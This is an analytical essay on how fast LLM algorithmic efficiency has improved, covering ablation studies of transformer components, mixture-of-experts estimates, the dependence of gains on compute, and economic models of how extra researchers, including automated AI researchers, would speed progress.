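Some evidence suggests that the estimate of 3× a year is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for data in the formula, at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated logarithmic rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a first-pass correction would divide that rate by about nine. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would become about 1.13×.

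Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill agrees that the difference could have many causes. In the newsletter, Ho calls the objection potentially devastating but still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because several approaches support that estimate. However, nearly all of those approaches use models that companies chose to build, so they could share the bias. Experiments that assign methods and compute independently avoid this bias.

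### Byrnes and Amodei

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress increased efficiency about 4× a year. He described a steady supply of "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and a few of about 10×. A 2020 paper by his team had estimated 1.68× a year, which matches the 16-month halving time for image recognition, and he thought the pace had increased since.

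In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) quotes this passage and finds the rate implausible. Seven years at 4× a year would give about 16,000×, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000× even if progress was slower at first. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that changes to architecture, optimizers and the like have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate allows up to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes combined, and 2× for newer or overlooked ones.

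Byrnes suspects that much of the difference comes from double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as fast, but someone who measures compute by the number of chips has already assumed that the new chips work as well as the old ones. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count the same gain twice. Such improvements are also limited, since no chip can exceed its maximum speed.

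Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Amodei has also seen results that companies don't publish, whereas Byrnes has no experience training language models. The two figures also measure different things, because Byrnes's 10× leaves out better data, the methods that made long texts practical, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which Amodei's multipliers may include.

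As a check, Byrnes looked at Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these factors for plausibility rather than measuring them, so other combinations that multiply to 600 would fit equally well. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100×, or about 1.9× a year.

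### How much of the gain is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading term for whatever extra compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and now they select and rewrite text for the tasks they care about. Millidge grants that real algorithmic gains have been growing recently, including reinforcement learning and the Muon optimizer, but counts reinforcement learning as largely a data gain too, because it needed better pre-trained models first.

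Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained a model on every combination, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections began with pages that Reddit users had linked to and ended with one filtered by a trained classifier. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the whole period and better recipes gave 3.7×.

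They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in all. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate the total.

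The experiment used very small models, which may exaggerate the value of data. Small networks have less capacity to spare for poor text than large ones, and heavy filtering would leave too little text for a large training run. Patel and Han also point out that much of the work on architectures was meant to keep large training runs stable, which doesn't help at this scale. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers and computer code, did worse on these general-knowledge questions than models trained on the older Reddit-based text.

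Ho accepts that better data probably accounts for most of the measured gain, but adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found rapid progress. Byrnes notes that better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it reduces perplexity. If so, the argument is a stronger objection to the 2025 estimates than to the eight-month halving time, which comes from the loss on ordinary text. The 2024 study can't show how much of the gain came from better data, because its formula doesn't separate better text from better use of text.

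If most of the gain comes from data, more of it may have come from work that many people could do in parallel. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by training on different selections and comparing the results. Such trials can run at the same time. But most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed stock of text.

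### Different histories with the same trend

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year for six years, for a total gain of 64×. At least three very different histories could produce this trend.

| | Chain | Branches | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | Six, each worth 2× and each needing the last | Six, each worth 2× and all independent | One, worth 2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and twice as much with every tenfold increase |
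| Why it took six years | Each step takes a year | One team made one advance a year | The largest training run grew tenfold a year, to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total gain after years 1 to 6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Time to reach 64× with six teams | 6 years | 1 year | 6 years, unless compute grows faster |

In the single-step history, nobody discovers anything after the first year. Extra researchers would achieve nothing, but a company that could afford 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would get the full 64× at once. Byrnes gives the transformer as an example, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the pre-training gain to advances of this type.

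Real progress could be any mixture of the three. It could also come from 44 small advances worth 1.1× each, which would multiply to about the same total and could form a chain or separate branches. The estimated rate is the same in every case, so the speed of the trend doesn't indicate the length of the chain.

A smooth trend could at least rule out a single large advance worth the same at every scale, because the total would jump when developers adopted it. The existing estimates are too imprecise even for this. The 2024 formula assumes steady exponential growth, so its trend would look smooth even if progress had jumped. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, it differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but only slightly when they placed the change in other years. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speedup,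 and they had too little data to rule out a smaller speedup.

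## Splitting the gain among individual advances, and the role of scale

Training experiments can show whether a gain in total efficiency came from one large advance or dozens of small ones, which the overall trend can't show. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the best-known advances to try to account for the 22,000× efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 2×. Nearly three-quarters of the gain they could account for came from the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the size of that gain depended on how much training compute had grown.

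### Changing one part at a time

The team first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. In each, they changed one component, retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each attention operation or small network, instead of after | 1.87× |
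| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positional encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| One learning-rate schedule instead of another | Under 1.05× |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between them reflects the distance between the two tokens. SwiGLU adds a gate to the activation function, and RMSNorm is layer normalization without subtracting the average.

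A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these models were still very poor. The measure also counts only arithmetic, so the table barely reflects that some of these changes make training less likely to fail, which matters a lot in an expensive run.

### Why the separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer, which undoes all of these changes except the optimizer and resembles the original 2017 version. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. In both comparisons, the measured gain is smaller than the product by a factor of about 2.7, though the second isn't independent evidence because it includes the first.

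Such a shortfall can have two opposite causes. Suppose that two parts together double a network's efficiency.

| | Each part helps only alongside the other | Either part does the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with neither, one or both | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Gain from each part, measured by removing it from the full network | 2× | 1× |
| Product of those two gains | 4× | 1× |
| Gain from each part, measured by adding it to the bare network | 1× | 2× |
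| Product of those two gains | 1× | 4× |

The true joint gain is 2× in both columns. Gundlach's team changed one part of an otherwise modern network at a time, and the product of the individual gains was too high, which fits the left-hand column. The parts of a modern transformer seem to work well together, so swapping one for an older version does more damage than it would in an older network. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

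Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, took the other approach and added methods to a plain network. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention on graphics chips) multiply to 3.65×, while the three methods together gave 3.48×. In a model with about 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92× and the joint gain was 1.80×. The three methods were therefore nearly independent.

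The overlap Gundlach's team found is also uncertain. They calculated the 1.33× from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When they compared individual training runs, the modern transformer was 2.7× as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

Even so, the experiments show that how much an advance helps can depend on other advances that weren't needed to discover it. Adam, for example, is older than the transformer, but many of the best LSTM language models used plain gradient descent or RMSprop, while Adam or AdamW became the usual choice for transformers. An ablation of a modern network therefore can't measure how much a component helped when it first appeared.

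One method can also depend on another in a way that isn't visible in the design of either. If A helps only once B is in place, a team that tries A too early will see no improvement and probably drop it, while a later team that has B can succeed with the same idea. A record of successful papers would then show B followed by A, although nobody needed B to think of A.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

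To find out whether gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and both versions of the transformer at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at 11 sizes and used the results to set the rate for every run. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

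Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

The transformer's gain depends mostly on the scaling exponents. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, so it grows in proportion to C⁰·³⁹. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The team measured a gain of 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4, and estimated about 77× at the compute levels of 2017.

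The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and transformers trained with gradient descent also scaled much like those trained with AdamW. The team therefore treated these later improvements as giving the same gain at every scale.

The gain from the Chinchilla correction depends on scale for a different reason. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules for dividing compute between parameters and text recommend similar models at small budgets and increasingly different ones as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. By this calculation, correcting the rule gains almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.4× at 10²² and 7.3× at 10²³.

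### Dividing up the total

The team extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, an early transformer with a well-chosen balance of model size and training text would be about 1,300 times as efficient as the LSTM. Developers following Kaplan's rule would have lost a factor of 3.7, so the team credits 352× to the transformer built under that rule and 3.7× to the Chinchilla correction. Everything else contributes a further factor of 2.6, roughly the measured 1.33× for the later components multiplied by an assumed 2× for mixtures of experts.

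Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, and each advance's share of the total is its share of the logarithm.

| Advance | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent advances therefore account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is about 2.1× a year. In an earlier version of the work, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930× and also attributed close to 90% of it to scale-dependent advances.

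Small models benefited far less. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the advances in the experiments gave a 7.9× gain. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers gives a total of about 76×, which is probably too high because the estimates may overlap.

The 3,360× total also falls short of the 22,000× the team set out to explain, by a factor of 6.5. Better data and tokenizers, which the total excludes, could fill the gap, as could small advances that nobody tested. A forum commenter objects, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the ablations cover six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. Forty advances worth 5% each would multiply to 7×, enough to fill the gap.

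### How reliable the split is

The main weakness is the extrapolation from LSTM runs that used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP to the models in the table, which were trained with more than 10,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With no measured point fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent advances still made up most of the gain, so their large share is much better supported than the 3,360× total.

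The result also depends on the team's choice of LSTM design. They based it on a strong recipe from 2017 and used a single layer. Two layers did worse at every size they tried, but they tried only small sizes, and Sutskever's 2014 translation system had used four layers. They also sent the training signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, though each text was 128 tokens long. Better settings might have changed the LSTM's exponent as well as its loss.

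More fundamentally, the "transformer" row combines several advances. The LSTM in these experiments had no shortcut connections or layer normalization, while the retro transformer had both. When Pöppel and colleagues rebuilt the LSTM, those two additions accounted for most of the improvement. The 352× is therefore the combined effect of attention, shortcuts, normalization and everything else that changed between the two designs. This is a large share of the gain for one transition, but it reflects several lines of research that different teams had developed in parallel.

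Studies of published models divide the gain very differently. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across developers raised efficiency by only 7.5×, while frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Efficiency differed between developers by up to 61×, so experiments based on public methods may miss large gains.

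The same study found the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000×. This does not contradict the slow progress that Gundlach's team found for small models, because the two results measure different things. A small model can do well on a test because it had better data or learned from a larger model, and the team's ablations exclude both.

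### Progress depends on the starting point

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that share a mixture-of-experts design and differ only in compute. They assume this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress relative to that baseline is zero. Relative to an LSTM, the same models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because compute grows over time and the transformers' advantage over the LSTM grows with it.

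Someone who tracked only the second measure could therefore report steady progress through years in which no one discovered anything new. Comparing against a more recent baseline would reveal the mistake.

### The disputed gain from mixtures of experts

The assumed 2× for mixtures of experts is one of the least certain numbers in the split. These models can have more parameters without much extra arithmetic because each token uses only a few of the experts. Gundlach and colleagues chose 2× as a cautious estimate from several comparisons and treated it as constant.

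Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a larger gain that grows with compute. They trained more than 300 models and predicted a gain of over 7× at 10²² FLOP for a mixture of experts that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion process each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

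Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated a compute saving of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10²⁵. The 40× figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had 3.7 billion parameters and their longest runs used 130 billion tokens, which is less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP even if every parameter were active. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a much lower figure, with an example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1.7×.

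Scale alone can't explain the gap between the 7× and 20× estimates, because both studies found that the gain grows with compute, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller budget. The studies also differ in design and in how they set the amount of training text for each model, and these choices can even reverse the trend. In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that mixtures of experts lose their advantage in large models, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little for the large ones. When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of text grow and split the experts into smaller ones, the advantage increased with size.

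Replacing the 2× in Gundlach's total with 7× would raise the total to about 11,800× and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. With 20×, the total would be about 33,600× and the transformer's share 56%. The transformer would remain the largest contributor in both cases, but the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale would nearly disappear.

An idea can also produce most of its value long after it first appears. The modern mixture of experts began in LSTMs in early 2017, but most of the benefit came years later, in much larger transformers.

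### Computing power as a predecessor

An advance can depend on hardware as well as on earlier ideas. Researchers may be unable to run a method at all, or they may test it at a size where it shows no benefit and give up. In both cases, the next advance requires faster or cheaper chips, and adding researchers with new ideas won't speed it up much.

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that this has been the usual pattern for the largest advances. Josephson worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, which sorts advances into those that help at every scale and those whose main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. The team estimated gains from published results, then tested some of the methods in their two small models. A gain below 1× means the method made training less efficient.

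| Method | Estimate from published results | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20× to 50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7× to 11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | 4.8× to 7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |

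Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Anyone who had tried it only in the smaller model would have had good reason to abandon it, because it roughly doubled the compute needed there. In the larger model it only broke even, so the experiment doesn't show that the method becomes valuable with scale. The team classifies the methods in the last two rows as independent of compute, but their gains shrank in the larger model.

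The figure of 20× to 50× for the transformer is generous. It is based on translation results, and the 50× comes from comparing a single transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. Training several networks takes several times as much compute as training one.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used for 36 pre-training innovations in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one.

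| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and didn't need a full training run to test. About half would have fit within the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half within the capacity of eight H100 chips. Excluding those nine, the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5× a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

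However, the compute researchers used can exceed what they needed, because those with more chips tend to run larger experiments even when small ones would do. Barnett also left out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and all the earlier work that each innovation built on. The first two omissions make innovations appear to have taken less compute than they did, and the third means that the totals don't cover a whole chain of dependencies.

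Hardware probably didn't delay the transformer by long. All the experiments in the original paper would take five or six days on the team's single eight-chip machine if the chips ran at full speed. If the 1.3× annual improvement in price also held before 2017, the same computation would have cost less than four times as much in 2012.

The Chinchilla correction is a better candidate for an advance that needed large computers. Following the old rule made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so people running small projects had no practical reason to question it. The study that corrected it used about 10²³ FLOP, which limited how many laboratories could have done it. But training GPT-3 had used about three times as much in 2020, so the compute required doesn't explain the whole delay.

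Developers may need algorithmic advances before they can use more compute. Tensor parallelism, which Barnett dates to 2019, splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, so developers can train a model that is too large for any one chip. It does the same arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain in an ablation would be 1. But without some method like this, developers could not have trained the models in which the transformer's advantage became so large. New methods can in turn depend on larger computers. One later method for combining several kinds of parallelism took very little total compute to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware with the capacity of nearly 500 H100s.

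### Whether cheap experiments are enough

A gain that grows with scale may still be easy to find at small scale. In the forum discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, one reply points out that researchers developed the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, around a ten-millionth of the compute used in a leading 2025 training run. On this view, it matters whether researchers can use small experiments to predict which methods will work in large models. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

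The evidence on the transformer supports this reply. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer was already 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one of the chips used in 2017 could perform in about two minutes. Measuring the two exponents took small models and a few days on eight older chips. A team could therefore have seen from small experiments that the transformer was better and that its lead grew with scale, but it would first have had to come up with the design. However, a 2021 study of speech models found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small sizes.

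Multi-query attention supports it too. The method lets all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the method cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in the original 2019 paper. This benefit appeared in a small model, whereas Josephson presents the method as having little benefit at small scale. Researchers could also have calculated that the benefit would grow with model size.

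These examples may be unusually favourable. As the same reply acknowledges, very large advances are easier to notice than typical ones, so researchers are likely to find them early and with little compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers need large experiments to rule these out, even if they can come up with them without such experiments.

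Josephson answers the objection by arguing that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading company but too large for most university groups to run. Such experiments may be large enough to show gains that depend on scale without a full training run. If so, compute limits how many teams can search for the next advance more than it limits when the advance becomes possible.

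Reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale more strictly, because it needs a pre-trained model that already solves some problems. An early team could have written down the algorithm but would have had no suitable model to apply it to. Both more compute and better data were ways to get a capable enough model, so better data might have substituted for scale even here.

### More compute and new pools of advances

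Forethought's 2026 analysis, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, compares two views of how researchers find advances. In the first, they draw from a fixed pool. An advance worth 3× today will still be worth 3× in two years, and larger training runs don't make it easier to find. In the second, each increase in compute opens a new pool. A method worth 3× today might be worth 100× later, and the larger gain would be much easier to notice.

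Under the second picture, the most important advances are unlikely to be delayed for long. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at current scales, and researchers would no longer need careful tuning to see the difference. Such an advance would depend less on any particular team or earlier paper as compute grew, though someone would still have to try a design of that general kind.

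Forethought also considers what would happen if compute stopped growing. Using the first version of Gundlach's results up to 2025, it compares a 21,400× gain when compute grows with a 155× gain when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The transformer again accounts for most of the 155×. This suggests that progress would be much slower with fixed compute. However, if each scale has its own pool of advances, the past is a poor guide to how many remain at today's scale, and there could be more than before.

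Some advances may also lose their value as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt large enough ones. A team that could start at the larger scale would never need such a method.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers an extreme version of the compute limit. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that a model's capability is

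C = min(A, T) × T.

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Further gains would require more compute, however many researchers were looking for better algorithms.

The same paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and chose their projects accordingly. If so, the advances of the past decade reflect what researchers were looking for more than what they could have found. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that help small training runs, as some university groups already do.

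The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this explanation. Contestants kept the model at nearly the same size and still made training about 35 times as fast in two years. Part of the speedup came from using the chips better, which doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and much of it came from ideas that researchers had developed elsewhere. But the speedup is large for a scale at which Gundlach's ablations showed so little improvement, and it came after people started competing to improve small models.

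## How far more researchers at once speed up progress

Economic models of research usually replace the graph of dependencies with a single exponent, λ, which determines how much faster a field advances when more people work on it at once. Economists estimate λ from decades when the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year. Forecasters now apply these estimates to AI systems that could multiply the number of researchers a hundredfold in a short time.

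### The standard equation

In most of these models,

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β.

A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of algorithms, R is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology improves, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many make it 1.41 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it 10 times as fast.

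*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this kind of model to one the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones attributed a λ below 1 to duplicated work, which becomes more common as more people search for ideas at the same time.

If duplication is random, however, λ varies with how crowded a field is. In the Poisson model of independent discovery, the λ for a small increase in researchers is μ/(e^μ − 1), where μ is the average number of successful attempts per ripe discovery. This is 0.95 when μ is 0.1, 0.58 when μ is 1, and 0.03 when μ is 5. So λ should be near 1 in a field full of untouched problems and near 0 in a very crowded one.

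Published models use different exponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology as a whole, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff uses 0.7. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) settles on 0.4 after surveying earlier estimates, but this is the effect of labour alone, with equipment as a separate input. For a hundredfold increase in researchers, 0.75 implies a speedup of 32× and 0.4 a speedup of 6.3×. The choice may matter less for forecast dates. A forum review, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, lowered Davidson's exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 and found that this delayed the model's forecasts by a few years.

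Historical data can't easily narrow the range. When technology grows at a steady rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so the data determine only the ratio λ/β. Suppose research input grows by 20% a year and algorithmic efficiency by 40%. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits this history, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.2. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times in the second. Even the ratio is uncertain for leading AI companies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that the most relevant field with reasonable data is ordinary software.

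### How the shape of the graph sets λ

A dependency graph implies its own λ, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the number of teams rises by 1%. If a field has many independent steps, λ is 1 until there are as many teams as open steps, and 0 after that. In the earlier ten-link chain, each link takes 2 months of waiting and 22 team-months of search. λ equals the share of a link's time that teams spend searching, which is 0.92 with one team, 0.52 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred.

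The table compares the speedup over a single team in three graphs with the speedup that two fixed values of λ predict. Each step in the first two graphs takes one team a year.

| Teams | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | 100 independent steps | Ten chains of ten steps | Ten links with divisible search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 178 | 100 | 10 | 11.9 |

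In the last column's field, growing from one team to ten speeds up progress 5.7 times, the next tenfold increase speeds it up 1.9 times, and the one after that 1.1 times. An economist who saw only the first increase would estimate a λ of 0.76, close to the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and would wrongly expect the next one to speed up progress another 5.7 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar possibility, that a growing population of AI researchers would take on the most parallelizable tasks first and get less from each addition.

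Past data can also make λ look too low. If teams have crowded onto a few fashionable steps, a manager can raise λ without any new discovery by spreading them across the open steps. This reduces duplication but not the 2 months of waiting, so two fields with the same measured λ could respond very differently to a large, well-coordinated workforce.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell argues that no fixed λ can hold for an unlimited number of researchers. In Trammell's example of a factory that builds robots, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard equation has no such limit. With a λ of 0.5, it implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could make a year's progress in ten minutes.

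Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever makes research easier to divide and recombine. For the factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI research, it includes software that coordinates teams of agents. Whichever input is scarcer sets the effective research input:

E = min(R, P),

where R is the raw research input and P is the most that today's parallelization technology can put to use. E replaces R in the standard equation. If P is 10,000 researchers, a field with 20,000 advances no faster than one with 10,000. Trammell thinks that R has usually been the scarcer of the two, in which case past growth contains little information about P.

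The ceiling matters most if AI systems take over AI research completely. Better algorithms would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so R would grow in proportion to A. Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast P grows:

1. P grows at least as fast as R. The ceiling never limits research, and the standard model's prediction stands.
2. P grows more slowly than R but still faster than ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates, but less quickly.
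3. P grows only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

For a numerical example, let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, and suppose that R and P start out equal.

| Increase in P each time A doubles | Growth rate after A has risen 16-fold |
|---|---|
| 2× or more (case 1) | 4 times the initial rate |
| 1.68× (case 2) | 2 times the initial rate |
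| 1.41× (case 3) | Same as the initial rate |

If P rose by less than 1.41× with each doubling, growth would slow down. In the standard model, the ratio λ/β alone determines whether growth explodes. That ratio is 2 in every row here, so even knowing it exactly wouldn't distinguish the cases. Nobody has measured how fast P grows, and Trammell presents the model with P as a reason to measure it rather than as a forecast.

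Switching from human to AI researchers could raise P a great deal at once. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though companies may eventually be able to make their agents more varied than a human team.

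### Shortening the links

The time each step in a dependency chain takes limits how fast progress can go, and better algorithms can shorten the steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers two main obstacles to rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips. A company can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because algorithmic advances have repeatedly made training runs and experiments more efficient.

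If each advance in the ten-link chain doubles efficiency and developers use the whole gain to shorten the next wait, the waits are 2 months, 1 month, half a month and so on, which add up to just under 4 months instead of 20. If each advance shortens the next wait by only 10%, the total is 13 months. Something like this happened in the NanoGPT speedrun, where each new record made the next change quicker to test.

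Leading companies, however, have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models, not to finish sooner. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in one version of their model. There, what matters is how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest model:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute of the largest model.

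If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest runs, x is 1,000. A better algorithm makes the compute for experiments and the compute for the largest runs go further by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change. Forethought's workaround then works only if x is higher or a company is willing to stop increasing the size of its largest runs.

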